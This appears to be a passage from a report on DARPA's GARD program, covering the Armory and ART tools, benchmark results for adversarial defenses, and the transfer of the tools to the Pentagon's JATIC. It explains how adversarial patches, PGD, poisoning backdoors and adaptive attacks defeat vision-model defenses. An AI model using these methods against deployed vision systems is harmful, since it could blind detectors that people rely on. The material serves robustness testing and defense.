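Many files in the repository come in pairs, one marked "undefended" and the other "defended", and the defended one usually applies a simple method such as JPEG compression. The metric tables in Armory's *Measurement Overview* include neither DFOM nor DIBD, so an analyst would calculate them from the separate results. DARPA also wanted the scores over many random samples of inputs, which multiplies the number of runs.

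The two unused entries in the table are the clean scores of the defended models. Armory measures them by default, so a tester can see from the full results file how much a defense lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

### The scenarios

An Armory scenario combines a task and a threat model with matching data, models and metrics. Armory's *Scenarios* lists the attacker's goal and means for each scenario. The main groups of scenarios are below.

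| Task | Data | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Label pictures | CIFAR-10, handwritten digits, overhead photographs | Any pixel, within a limit |
| Identify a local climate zone | Matched radar and optical images | The data from one of the two sensors |
| Detect objects | Overhead images, photographs of printed patches, simulated city scenes | A patch |
| Track pedestrians | Simulated video | A patch that keeps the same pattern in every frame |
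| Recognize actions in video | Clips of 101 kinds of action | A patch, a border, selected frames or a flicker |
| Transcribe speech or identify a speaker | Recorded speech | The digital recording |
| Resist poisoned training | Traffic signs, CIFAR-10, spoken commands, everyday objects | Some of the training data |

MITRE contributed many of these scenarios. The simulated city scenes, made with a driving simulator called CARLA, contain a green rectangle like a film studio's green screen. Armory replaces it with the attacker's pattern and uses stored lighting data to make the pattern look printed. In scenes that include a depth sensor, the attacker alters both the color and the depth readings. An earlier dataset, DAPRICOT, uses the same method with real photographs. It covers 15 scenes with green screens in three shapes, at three distances, three heights and three camera angles, for 1,215 combinations.

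The green screen lets a tester create a new patch for every defense, which would be very slow with a printer and a camera. The tests are less realistic, though, because all the attacks in these scenarios are digital except for the photographs of printed patches. How well a rendered patch stands in for a printed one depends on the quality of the simulation.

In the poisoning scenarios, however, the attack comes before training. In one audio test, the attacker mixes a quiet clapping sound into some clips of one spoken command and labels them as a different command. Six configuration files set the poisoned share at 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30%. After training on the poisoned data, the model classifies clean test clips. Armory then adds the clapping to the test clips of the targeted command, and the model classifies the test clips again. Armory's poisoning guide has separate measures for accuracy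 on clean data and the attack's success rate. A tester needs both because a model with a backdoor can score normally on clean clips.

Armory also compares poisoning defenses with two artificial ones. A "random filter" discards training samples at random, and a "perfect filter" removes exactly the poisoned ones. A defense that does no better than the random filter provides no useful information about which samples are poisoned. The perfect filter's result is roughly the best any filtering method could achieve.

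Two Six released new versions of Armory to match GARD's evaluation rounds. The fifth round added detection and tracking in simulated streets. The sixth added overhead views, tracking of several people at once and poisoned audio, and the seventh added poisoned object detectors. Version 0.19.0, for the eighth round, came out in October 2023, a month before the program's planned end.

### What IBM had built and what GARD added

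IBM published its description of ART in 2018, the year before DARPA solicited GARD. In the paper's text for version 1.0.0, Nicolae and colleagues described 18 evasion attacks, including PGD, FGSM and an adversarial patch, and nine defenses against altered inputs, including adversarial training and JPEG compression. The wrapper design was already in place, and IBM had released the code under the permissive MIT license.

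DARPA said that ART came from outside GARD, where it had served as "an academic-to-academic sharing platform". The agency said GARD was working to develop the library further by adding datasets, evaluation methods and complete processes. Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that GARD took IBM's existing library and "made it better".

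ART's coverage of poisoning changed the most. The 2018 paper's poisoning chapter deals only with detecting bad training data. By 2022 ART had more poisoning attacks and defenses than any other library, according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field. The library included attacks that lower overall accuracy, attacks aimed at particular inputs, and backdoors. GARD covered poisoning and was running for most of that time, but some of the growth could have happened without it, because IBM, a GARD partner, had its own reasons to develop the library.

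Armory's release notes show how closely the two projects worked. Armory moved from ART 1.2 to ART 1.16 over the program, and until late 2020 it ran on ART's unfinished development version. In 2022 Two Six upgraded to ART 1.10.3 partly to get an improved attack on video trackers, which one of GARD's scenarios used. Other work stayed in Armory, whose repository has a folder of "experimental" ART attacks, including versions of patch attacks with random placement or with changes to the depth readings. Two Six's notes don't record who paid for each change, so they can't be used to separate GARD's funding exactly from IBM's.

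Armory's documentation credits a DARPA contract, and Two Six designed Armory around GARD's evaluations. Armory's dependence on ART continued after GARD ended, since the guide to its successor package, armory-library, still tells users to take attacks from ART or from armory-library itself. ART has moved to the LF AI & Data Foundation, a nonprofit host for open-source projects, according to Armory's *Adversarial Robustness Test Bed*.

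### The December 2021 release

DARPA's December 21, 2021 release brought together Armory, ART, the APRICOT patch dataset and Google's self-study material for outside researchers. DARPA credited Two Six, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. Draper compared the approach to cryptography, where specialists publish their methods so that others can try to break them.

At least two of the four parts had been public for some time. ART dated from 2018, and *APRICOT* described its photographs as a publicly released dataset in December 2019. GARD was due to start that month, so most of the work on the photographs was probably finished before the program began. The release mainly put everything in one place, with Armory as the way to run it.

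APRICOT contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real surroundings. Its makers designed the patches against three object detectors trained on COCO, a large public collection of labeled photographs. Each patch is meant to make a detector report one of ten kinds of object where none is present. DARPA said in its announcement that the dataset lets users "project things in 3D", which fits DAPRICOT's green screens better than APRICOT's fixed photographs. Researchers have used APRICOT to test defenses.

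Draper said Google's collection of deliberately broken defenses was meant to help testers avoid common mistakes in evaluation. Armory alone could not do that, because it would run a badly chosen attack as reliably as a well-chosen one.

### How a run can mislead

The operator chooses the strength of the attack. Three CIFAR-10 files in the Armory repository have the same description, "Baseline cifar10 image classification", and the same limit of 0.031, but they differ in the number and size of the steps.

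PGD starts each color value at a random point within 0.031 of its original, a range 0.062 wide. Suppose the most harmful value is always at one end of that range and the gradient points there at every step. A value that starts at the opposite end has to travel 0.062, and the average distance is half that. If the starting points are spread evenly, the share of values that reach the harmful end is the distance the attack can cover divided by 0.062.

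| File | Steps | Step size | Distance covered | Share of values that reach the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cifar_short` | 2 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 23% |
| `proxy_model` | 20 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 65% |
| `custom_attack` | 20 | 0.007 | 0.140 | 100% |

An attack can succeed without moving every value all the way, so these shares are not success rates. But a two-step attack leaves most of the permitted change unused, so a model that survives it has passed an easier test than the limit of 0.031 suggests. Readers need the file along with the score, because they can't tell from "PGD, limit 0.031" alone which test was run. Armory's published baseline tables for simulated scenes list the attack's learning rate and number of iterations beside each result. They also give the test size, which was only 31 for one group of results.

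A stronger setting does not help if the attack does not suit the defense. The last two files in the table come from a tutorial on adaptive attacks in the same repository. In one of its examples, the defense rounds every color value to the nearest multiple of 1/256 before passing it to the model. This moves a value by at most 1/512, or about 0.002, so it offers very little protection against changes of 0.031.

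But a tiny change in a color value usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it doesn't change the picture. After 20 steps, or 2,000, the picture still has only the random noise it started with, and the defense appears to work. The tutorial's solution is to compute the gradient on a copy of the model without rounding, then test the resulting picture on the model with rounding. An attacker who knows about the defense would do the same.

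In another of the tutorial's examples, the defense erases a randomly placed rectangle covering half of each picture. The gradient for one erasure is a poor guide to the next, so the attack averages the loss over 100 random erasures before each step. The attack in the third example uses the unmodified gradient and runs PGD toward each wrong label in turn until one succeeds. These attacks are short, and since release 0.12.3 Armory has had a tool for replacing a model's gradient function. But the tester still has to understand the defense and write the attack, rather than just select PGD from the library.

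In one of Armory's early baselines, a classifier of overhead photographs with a JPEG defense was 92% accurate on clean pictures and 40% accurate when the attacker added one noise pattern designed to work on any picture. The evaluators had built the attack on the undefended model, so it did not account for the compression. An attacker who knew about the JPEG step would probably push accuracy below 40%, and the documentation properly labels the test "grey-box". APRICOT has the same weakness because its patches were printed before anyone tested new defenses on them.

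Faults in the software can also weaken an attack. Two Six added a poisoning attack called Witches' Brew in release 0.15.0 and discovered by release 0.15.3 that the scenario had been giving the attack an untrained model. The attack uses the model's gradients to design the poison, so defenses tested against the faulty version probably scored too well. Other releases fixed a patch that did not always cover its green screen and strengthened a patch attack on object detectors. Scores from different versions may therefore not be comparable, even with the same configuration file.

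A score applies only to the scenario that produced it. In the test on overhead photographs, the same model with the same JPEG defense kept 40% accuracy against a noise pattern but only 21% against a patch. An existing scenario may not be useful for a different sensor or kind of target. Armory lets users bring in their own datasets, models and attacks from outside repositories, so a military tester with infrared images from a drone could build a suitable scenario. The tester would first have to wrap the model for ART, obtain labeled images and write a threat model for the enemy the drone is likely to meet.

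## What the research found about defenses that work and fail

Two Six prepared Armory for eight rounds of GARD evaluations, but no DFOM or DIBD scores from them are known to be public. DARPA's May 2022 program synopsis contains no results. The scores probably exist, because the evaluation team had to deliver its test results to the agency. Without them, people outside the program can't tell whether any team reached the final goals for images, a DFOM of 0.95 and a DIBD of 3. The public evidence comes from individual papers, and it isn't always clear which ones GARD funded.

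*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) acknowledges a DARPA contract and cites GARD, but it deals with physical attacks. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) is closer to the program's goal because it describes a defense, which removes patches from an image before it reaches an object detector. A small network marks the pixels that look like part of a patch, a second step expands the marked area to a full square, and the defense blacks out that square. Some of the tests used a model supplied with Armory, and two of the five authors were at the University of Maryland, which held a GARD agreement, but neither fact shows that GARD funded the work.

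Researchers usually score object detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. A detector scores well if it finds most of the real objects, draws its boxes in about the right places and reports few things that aren't there. On COCO photographs, Liu and colleagues' undefended detector scored 49.0 without an attack and 14.4 when an attacker controlled a square of 100 × 100 pixels. With the defense it scored 45.0 under attack and still 49.0 without one. In GARD's formula, that gives

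$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{45.0-14.4}{49.0-14.4} = 0.88$$

which would clear the Phase 2 goal of 0.7 and miss the Phase 3 goal of 0.95. The team also attacked the whole pipeline, patch remover included, and reported that the defense held.

### How well a printed patch works

*APRICOT*, MITRE's set of patch photographs, is the best public record of how printed patches work in real settings. MITRE designed 60 patches, a circle and a square for each combination of ten object types and three detectors, and printed them about 10 inches across. Twenty volunteers used cell phones to take 1,011 photographs of the patches in public places, indoors and outdoors, in the summer of 2019. Each photograph contains one patch, which usually covers about 2% of the picture.

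For comparison, MITRE also pasted the patches digitally into COCO images. The table shows how often the patches succeeded against the detector they were designed to attack. The figures for printed patches combine indoor and outdoor scenes.

| Detector | Reported the intended object: digital | Printed | Reported any false object: digital | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
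| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Most of the drop probably comes from the size of the patches, not from printing and photographing them. The digitally pasted patches covered 5 to 25% of the picture, far more than most of the printed ones. Reweighting the digital success rates to match the photographs' mix of small, medium and large patches lowers them to about 9% for Faster R-CNN, 6% for SSD and 8% for RetinaNet. Printed patches did better than that on Faster R-CNN, equally well on SSD and worse on RetinaNet. This is a rough check because the size classes are coarse, but in all 11 photographs where a Faster R-CNN patch filled more than a tenth of the frame, the detector reported the object the attacker intended. To get a realistic result, a tester has to know how close the camera will get, since that affects how much of the frame a patch fills.

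Keeping a detector's design secret gave uneven protection. Printed patches designed against Faster R-CNN never made SSD report the intended object, but patches designed against SSD made Faster R-CNN report it 14% of the time, more often than they did with SSD itself.

MITRE also trained a detector to find the patches, which reached an average precision (AP) of 94.3. A version trained on squares and circles of random noise reached 93.6, so the detector was mostly responding to shape, color and busy texture. MITRE warned that an attacker who knew about the detector could make patches that look more like natural scenes.

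Defenses do well on these photographs. Liu and colleagues cut the rate at which patches made the detector report the intended object from 7.97% to 2.17%, and *PAD* (2024) reports 2.27% for a method that needs no prior examples of patches. But the 2019 patches rarely fooled Liu and colleagues' detector even without a defense, and they were not designed to get past either defense.

### Thirteen defenses, tested again

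By 2020 nearly every new defense came with a test against an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether those tests were good enough. They chose 13 defenses based on a variety of ideas, all accepted at leading machine-learning conferences, then built an attack for each one and got around all 13.

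One defense combined several networks that its designers had trained to disagree with one another. The designers claimed 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, after attacks of only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues kept the same networks and the same limit and improved the attack a little at a time:

1. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%.
2. Running 50 steps cut it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%.
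3. Repeating the attack three times on each picture cut it to 7%.
4. Switching to an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture and works back toward the original cut it to 5%, and repeating that attack on the remaining pictures brought it to 0%.

The defense did not change between 48.4% and 0%. The other cases needed more thought. The table shows six of the 13 cases, all on CIFAR-10.

| Idea behind the defense | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy left |
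|---|---|---|
| Keep only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Combine networks through an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Combine networks trained to disagree | 48.4% | 0% |
| Blend each input with other pictures | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Delete random pixels and rebuild the picture, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
| Check each label with its own adversarially trained detector | 55% | 37% |

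Some of these networks kept a good deal of accuracy, but little of it came from the defenses. The network behind the blending defense scored 42.5% without blending. Adversarial training alone would have given the pixel-deleting network more than 40%, so adding the defense lowered its accuracy. Its designers had trained it against an attack that did not average over the random deletions, and it never learned to resist one that did.

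Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers of the defense with a detector for each label had done everything right, and expected it to survive. But the designers had tested it with an attack that tried to raise the score of every wrong label's detector at once. An attacker only needs to raise one, so their attack wasted much of the small change it was allowed to make to the input. Aiming at one wrong label at a time reduced the defense's accuracy to 37%.

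These attacks can take a lot of computation. The defense that keeps only the strongest signals makes the gradient jump around so much that Tramèr and colleagues averaged it over 20,000 random points at each of 100 steps. That is two million gradient calculations per picture, compared with 20 in the hardest test that Mądry and colleagues ran.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy worked on all 13 defenses. They also found that the technical tools already existed and that the testing method was at fault. (The 13 were not a random sample, and Tramèr and colleagues did not claim that the underlying ideas were worthless.)

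### What has survived for image classifiers

Adversarial training has held up best. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine defenses that do extra computation on every input, such as cleaning the image with another network. All nine were less accurate under attack than reported. The highest reported accuracy was 79.2% on CIFAR-10, with attackers limited to the usual change of 8 out of 255 per pixel value. That defense scored 66.6% when retested, the same as its adversarially trained network scored without it. Four of the nine made an already robust network weaker.

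One of the nine defenses did raise a network's robustness, from 0% to 33.7%, though its designers had claimed 69.7%. It also needed 176 times as much computing time as the plain network, which would rule it out for most cameras that have to react quickly.

The 66.6% accuracy under attack is well above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017, although the two figures come from different attacks. It shows how far adversarial training had come by 2022 and may not be the current record. An attacker making slight changes could still cause a wrong answer on a third of the small photographs, which the model had to sort into only ten categories.

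*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the arms race that DARPA saw in 2019. It finds that adversarial training does make models more robust, but that it has the same limits of cost and coverage that DARPA found and lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Draper also told the Open Source Initiative in 2023 that a developer gives up "a little bit of accuracy" to get a more robust system.

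### Object detectors in 2025 and 2026

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough recent figures for detectors. It tested 11 defenses on 11 detectors, using 94 kinds of patch made with 13 attack methods. The main task was to find people wearing a patch meant to hide them. For some of the defenses, the table gives the AP averaged over all the detectors and the worst result on any detector.

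| Defense | Average AP under attack | Worst AP | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | | |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 seconds |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 32 seconds |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 seconds |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 seconds |
| Segment and Complete | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 seconds |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 seconds |

A good defense more than doubles the score, and Segment and Complete, like NutNet, is fast enough for some live video. But the attackers in this comparison had full knowledge of the detectors and none of the defenses. When Zheng and colleagues attacked the defenses as well, most of them performed worse. They describe Segment and Complete as "easily bypassed", though its designers had reached a very different conclusion in 2021.

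Liu and colleagues had also trained their defense, Segment and Complete, on too narrow a range of patches. It scored only 4.2 against one style of patch, but 71.3 after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on a wider collection that did not include that style. The defense also did poorly against patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a picture of a dog. These patches are less effective as attacks, leaving the undefended detector with an AP of more than 70, but Segment and Complete recovered almost none of the lost AP.

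Zheng and colleagues rated PAD as relatively robust to adaptive attacks, partly because it contains a large, complex model whose gradients are hard for an attacker to use. They gave a similar reason for the resilience of DIFFender, whose random steps make an adaptive attack harder to train. There is reason for caution, because hard-to-use gradients and randomness also protected several of the 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied, until someone found another way to compute the attack. The case for Zmask is stronger because it targets the unusually strong signals that a patch needs to work, so an attacker who suppresses those signals weakens the patch. But Zmask had the lowest worst-case score in the benchmark, even without an adaptive attack.

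Printed patches behaved much like MITRE's. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 kinds of printed patch with a phone, and the undefended detector's AP rose from about 60 at close range to 85 at nine meters. The defenses did worst when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on. PAD lost much of its advantage because it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the image.

*ARMOR* (2026) comes closer to a military problem, using printed patches on car roofs and an overhead detector. The table shows the detector's average confidence, from 0 to 1, that the car is there.

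| Conditions | Undefended, no patch | Undefended, patch | ARMOR, no patch | ARMOR, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Side street with motion blur | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The patch nearly hid the car from the undefended detector, and the defense restored most of the detector's confidence. With motion blur, however, the defended detector was much less confident about cars without patches, which matters for a moving drone. The patches were transfer attacks, so they were not designed against ARMOR. The researchers also tried patches placed around the car, but designing these to beat the defense would have taken over 600 times as much computing as making roof patches, so they reused an existing one.

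### What a certified defense guarantees

A certified defense comes with a proof that would end the arms race between attackers and defenders for the threat model it covers. Certified defenses against patches usually hide parts of the picture. ObjectSeeker, one of two certified defenses in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, draws lines across the picture and makes copies with everything on one side of a line blacked out. If the attacker has one patch of limited size, some of those copies will hide it completely, so the detector's answer on them doesn't depend on what the attacker prints.

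The defender can therefore check an object in a test picture as follows:

$$\text{for every } \ell \in \mathcal{L} \text{ there is an } m \in \mathcal{M} \text{ such that } \ell \subseteq m \text{ and the detector finds the object in } x \odot (1-m)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of places where the patch could be, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of blacked-out regions, and $x \odot (1-m)$ is the picture $x$ with region $m$ blacked out. If the condition holds, no patch of that size can hide the object. The condition fails when every region that covers the patch also covers too much of the object, which is a problem for a patch on a car's roof.

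With one patch in the scene and YOLOv3 as the detector, the two certified defenses, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, scored 69.2 and 68.5, while NutNet, which has no proof, scored 87.4. These scores are for one particular attack and do not give the share of people for whom the proof holds. The proof also assumes a limit on the size and number of patches, and the computation required rises steeply with the number. If hiding one patch takes 60 copies, hiding two that could be anywhere takes up to 60 × 60, or 3,600. Zheng and colleagues gave no certified scores for three patches.

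Liu and colleagues' defense has a narrower guarantee. If the area marked by the small network differs from the real patch by no more than a set fraction of the patch's size, the filled-out square will cover the whole patch. But the network isn't guaranteed to be that accurate, so an adaptive attacker can target it.

For slight changes to every pixel, the usual method is randomized smoothing. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If a share $p$ of the copies receive that label and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no change smaller than

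$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.32. An attacker who moves all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 out of 255 makes a change of size 1.74, more than five times the guaranteed amount. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to classify. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that these guarantees typically cover less than changes too small for a person to notice.

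A proof also doesn't cover attacks outside its threat model. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey, cites the "Shadow Attack", which beat certified defenses by making changes that still look natural to a person. Those changes are larger than the guarantee allows, so the attack doesn't disprove the mathematics.

### Did GARD build state-of-the-art defenses?

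Official statements have credited GARD with building state-of-the-art defenses, which can be true even if those defenses are easy to defeat. Segment and Complete is an example, if it counts as a GARD defense. It beat every alternative that its designers tried in 2021, including adversarial training. By 2025 it ranked sixth of the nine defenses without a proof in Zheng and colleagues' main comparison, and it failed against attackers who knew about it. Without DFOM and DIBD scores, nobody can show that the program's other defenses did better.

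Draper was more modest than the official claim, telling the Open Source Initiative that the practice of defending AI was ahead of the theory, which still had "a long way to go". He wanted a number that shows how much security a user is getting, as key length does for encryption, and said the field had no equivalent. Developing a theory of what makes a system defensible was the first of GARD's three objectives, and by his account it was unfinished a year before the program was due to end.

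### What a tester can conclude from an attack

A successful attack is strong evidence that a defense has a flaw, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it is safe, and how weak depends on the attack. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that a defense has a serious flaw, and that a standard PGD run would expose it 40% of the time. If PGD fails, the chance of a flaw falls from 50% to $0.3/(0.3+0.5)$, or about 38%. If the tester instead runs an adaptive attack that would expose the flaw 90% of the time, and it fails, the chance falls from 50% to about 9%.

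Several signs in Tramèr and colleagues' cases suggest that an attack failed because it was weak:

- **Accuracy stays high at an absurd limit.** The error-correcting defense reported nearly 40% accuracy when every color value could move by half its full range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn any picture plain gray, so no classifier could do better than guessing, which is 10% with ten labels.
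- **Knowing the defense doesn't help.** An adaptive attack should nearly always do better than one that ignores the defense.
- **More effort keeps lowering the score.** If accuracy is still falling as the tester adds steps or restarts, the attack has not finished.
- **A crude attack beats a refined one.** When one FGSM step finds failures that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends that testers who run several attacks count a picture as safe only if it survives all of them. For example, if a model misclassifies 50 of 100 pictures under one attack and the other 50 under a second, its accuracy is 50% against each attack alone, but an attacker who can choose between them for each picture reduces it to zero.

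Apparently successful attacks also need checking. One of the 13 defenses was so random that it mislabeled 5 to 10% of unaltered pictures when they were submitted again, so a single wrong answer was weak evidence that an attack had worked. An attack's changes to the picture must also stay within the threat model. Even then, a flaw found digitally may matter less in the field. A patch that works when pasted over a quarter of the picture might do nothing on a vehicle that fills a fiftieth of it. Measuring this difference requires the real camera at the real distance. A later DARPA program, SABER, took on testing whole fielded systems.

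## How the tools passed from DARPA to the Chief Digital and AI Office

On November 21, 2022, the test and evaluation directorate of the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) asked companies to propose prototype software for testing AI models. The office wanted the software for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of compatible tools for the whole Defense Department. At the time, CDAO was in its first year and GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024.

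According to IC News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge*, companies had until January 3, 2023, to respond. CDAO planned to choose vendors for prototypes in fiscal 2023 and develop the successful ones into finished products. It limited the call to models that classify images or detect objects in them, and excluded:

- other kinds of AI, such as language models and autonomous agents
- tests of how a model works inside a larger system, with human users or in operational conditions
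- monitoring of models on devices in the field
- simulated environments

CDAO said that other programs, or JATIC in later years, would take up these subjects. *DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (Bennet, 2022) reported several of them as goals of JATIC, which was true, at most, of its long-term plans.

Much of what GARD had built therefore fell outside the call, including Armory's speech and video tests and its simulated streets. Its tests on still photographs were much closer to what CDAO wanted.

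### Two versions of Armory

Two Six Technologies began its JATIC work in 2023 by copying GARD's version of Armory in full. The company said in *Armory open-source strategy*, a memo to JATIC's leaders, that it had expected the copy to "diverge radically from its origin", and that the copy had done so. Two Six kept the copy on a closed JATIC server at first because CDAO had not decided how to handle open-source software.

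Under the memo's plan, the JATIC copy would replace the GARD version on GitHub by the end of 2023 and become the next public release of Armory. Two Six chose a new package name, armory-library, to replace armory-testbed, and switched to version numbers based on the date, so 23.12 would be the December 2023 release. Until the public release, other JATIC contractors could install the software under a temporary name, "charmory".

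Two Six planned to treat the GitHub copy of Armory as the authoritative one. JATIC's server would check it for changes about once a minute and copy them. Bug reports from the public would reach JATIC this way, but JATIC's internal planning notes would stay off the public site. Only Two Six employees could approve changes to the code. Two Six kept the MIT license, so another contractor could legally take over the code if Two Six stopped maintaining it.

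The first release of armory-library came out on August 2, 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, ahead of the planned date. The memo described the GARD version's 0.18 series as probably the last, but Two Six released version 0.19.0 that October for GARD's eighth round of evaluations. For several months, Two Six maintained two versions of Armory for two sponsors.

### What JATIC tested in early 2024

By February 2024 CDAO was presenting JATIC to possible users. In CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides from that month, the office divided the testing of AI into four kinds, and JATIC covered only the first:

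1. **Model testing:** measuring the model and its data on their own.
2. **Systems integration testing:** checking that the model works reliably and securely inside a larger system.
3. **Human systems integration testing:** checking that the system helps people understand a situation and make decisions.
4. **Operational testing:** trying the system on representative missions, in a realistic environment and against realistic adversaries.

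For a drone that detects vehicles, JATIC's tools could measure how often the detector finds vehicles in stored pictures. They were not meant to test the detector on the drone's own computer or with a soldier reading the screen. CDAO explained that the same model-testing tools could serve many missions, while later stages of testing required detailed knowledge of each one. Focusing on model testing made sense for an office serving the whole department, but the effect of a printed patch on a moving vehicle has to be tested partly in those later stages.

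CDAO named three problems for JATIC to solve. Testers in the department knew too little about AI, tools were difficult to use across different computer systems and missions, and few tools reproduced realistic operating conditions. Programs were spending money on their own test resources but also wanted shared ones. Kitware, a software company working on JATIC, also wrote in *CDAO JATIC* that programs were building separate tools with little guarantee that they would work together.

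The February 2024 slides list 11 tools.

| Tool | Developer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | IBM | Attacks and defenses |
| Armory | Two Six | Large-scale evaluation of attacks and defenses |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit | Kitware | Realistic changes to images, based on models of sensors |
| rAI Toolbox | MIT | Altered images for robustness tests |
| XAI Toolkit | Kitware | Maps of the image areas that influenced a prediction |
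| Dataset analysis metrics library | ARiA | Comparison of datasets |
| Terminus | MORSE Corp | Division of data into training and test sets |
| RealLabel | MORSE Corp | Detection of likely labeling errors |
| Gradient | MORSE Corp | Test reports in PowerPoint |
| jatic toolbox | MIT | Common interfaces for the other tools |
| Nebari | Quansight | Platform for data science work |

CDAO mentioned adversarial attacks only in its descriptions of ART and Armory. It also offered RAVEN, a package of open-source software for organizations without their own platform for storing models and running tests. Anyone with a military, government or federally funded research center email address could sign up for access to the tools.

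CDAO intended its testing guidance to let testers "without AI/ML expertise" reach an 80 to 90% solution. That may be realistic for measuring accuracy on labeled pictures, but it is harder for deliberate attacks, since Tramèr and colleagues found that nobody could automate the design of an adaptive attack. A tester without that expertise can run PGD but may not realize when a defense has made the attack ineffective.

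### Turek's statement and GARD's last budget

On March 27, 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which published a transcript as *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). He said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defenses against noise patterns and physical attacks, and that "some of those tools and capabilities have been provided to CDAO." DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* includes the quotation but does not report that he named the tools.

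Turek called CDAO a natural partner because DARPA works on technology at an early stage, while CDAO serves the whole department and can offer tools to many users and adapt them for defense work. He also said that GARD's research teams and researchers at Google had developed new algorithms, and that DARPA was releasing open-source tools to a wider public at the same time.

GARD was almost out of money by then. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon requested $10 million for the program in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024, and nothing for fiscal 2025. Actual spending in the final year may have been higher or lower than the request. The Pentagon's budget documents described a plan to move GARD's capabilities to other parts of the department in fiscal 2024, as the program wound down. From October 2024, any further work on the tools would need funding from outside GARD.

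### Code, people, contracts and defenses

The clearest public evidence of a handoff is in the code. Two Six's copy of Armory became a JATIC product, and ART was on CDAO's list. The office marked both as existing open-source software, so it could have downloaded them without DARPA's help. It gained more from paying to have the tools adapted for its testers.

Largely the same people worked on the tools after the move. Two Six, which had built Armory, gave one contact address for the developers of both versions and told JATIC's leaders that its team had more than three years' experience with the public project. IBM also continued, moving from its work for GARD to a version of ART adapted for JATIC.

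DARPA did not pass its contract to CDAO. The README for GARD's version of Armory, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, credits only a DARPA contract. In its *armory library*, Two Six Technologies credits the same DARPA contract and a separate Army contract for JATIC. The Army contract's number contains the digits 23, which in federal numbering normally indicate fiscal 2023, so the new work had its own funding long before Turek spoke.

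The evidence of a transfer is weakest for defenses, even though Turek discussed them just before mentioning the transfer. CDAO's list contains no separate defense from a GARD research team. ART includes defenses, but JPEG compression and adversarial training were already in the 2018 version, before GARD began. The list also leaves out MITRE's patch photographs and Google's collection of broken defenses. CDAO may have received other items that it did not list publicly, but in February 2024 it showed its testers software for finding weaknesses, along with whatever defenses ART and Armory contained.

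JATIC drew on DARPA's Explainable AI program as well as GARD. Kitware had taken its XAI Toolkit from the Explainable AI program and spent a year producing an initial version before JATIC. GARD's tools also needed rebuilding before they suited a different kind of user.

### Why Armory became a library

GARD had to compare many defenses on equal terms, so its scenarios and containers kept everything else the same. A Pentagon tester, by contrast, usually has to examine one model using images from a particular mission and a computer system that someone else has already chosen.

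CDAO wanted tools that testers could install in different environments and connect to platforms such as Databricks and SageMaker, which companies use to store and run models and keep records of experiments. Because the department expected to retrain models often, CDAO wanted tests to run automatically on each new version. Armory was a self-contained testbed that would have been awkward to fit into that process, so Two Six turned it into a Python library, a collection of functions that testers can call from their own programs.

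| | GARD's Armory | armory-library |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a test | One command and a configuration file | The tester's own Python program |
| Software versions | Fixed in a container | Those on the tester's system |
| Model and data | Usually supplied with a scenario | Usually supplied by the tester |
| Type of data | Images, video, sound and radar | Images |
| Attacks | Evasion and poisoning | Evasion |
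| Records | A results file | A log in MLflow, an open-source experiment tracker |

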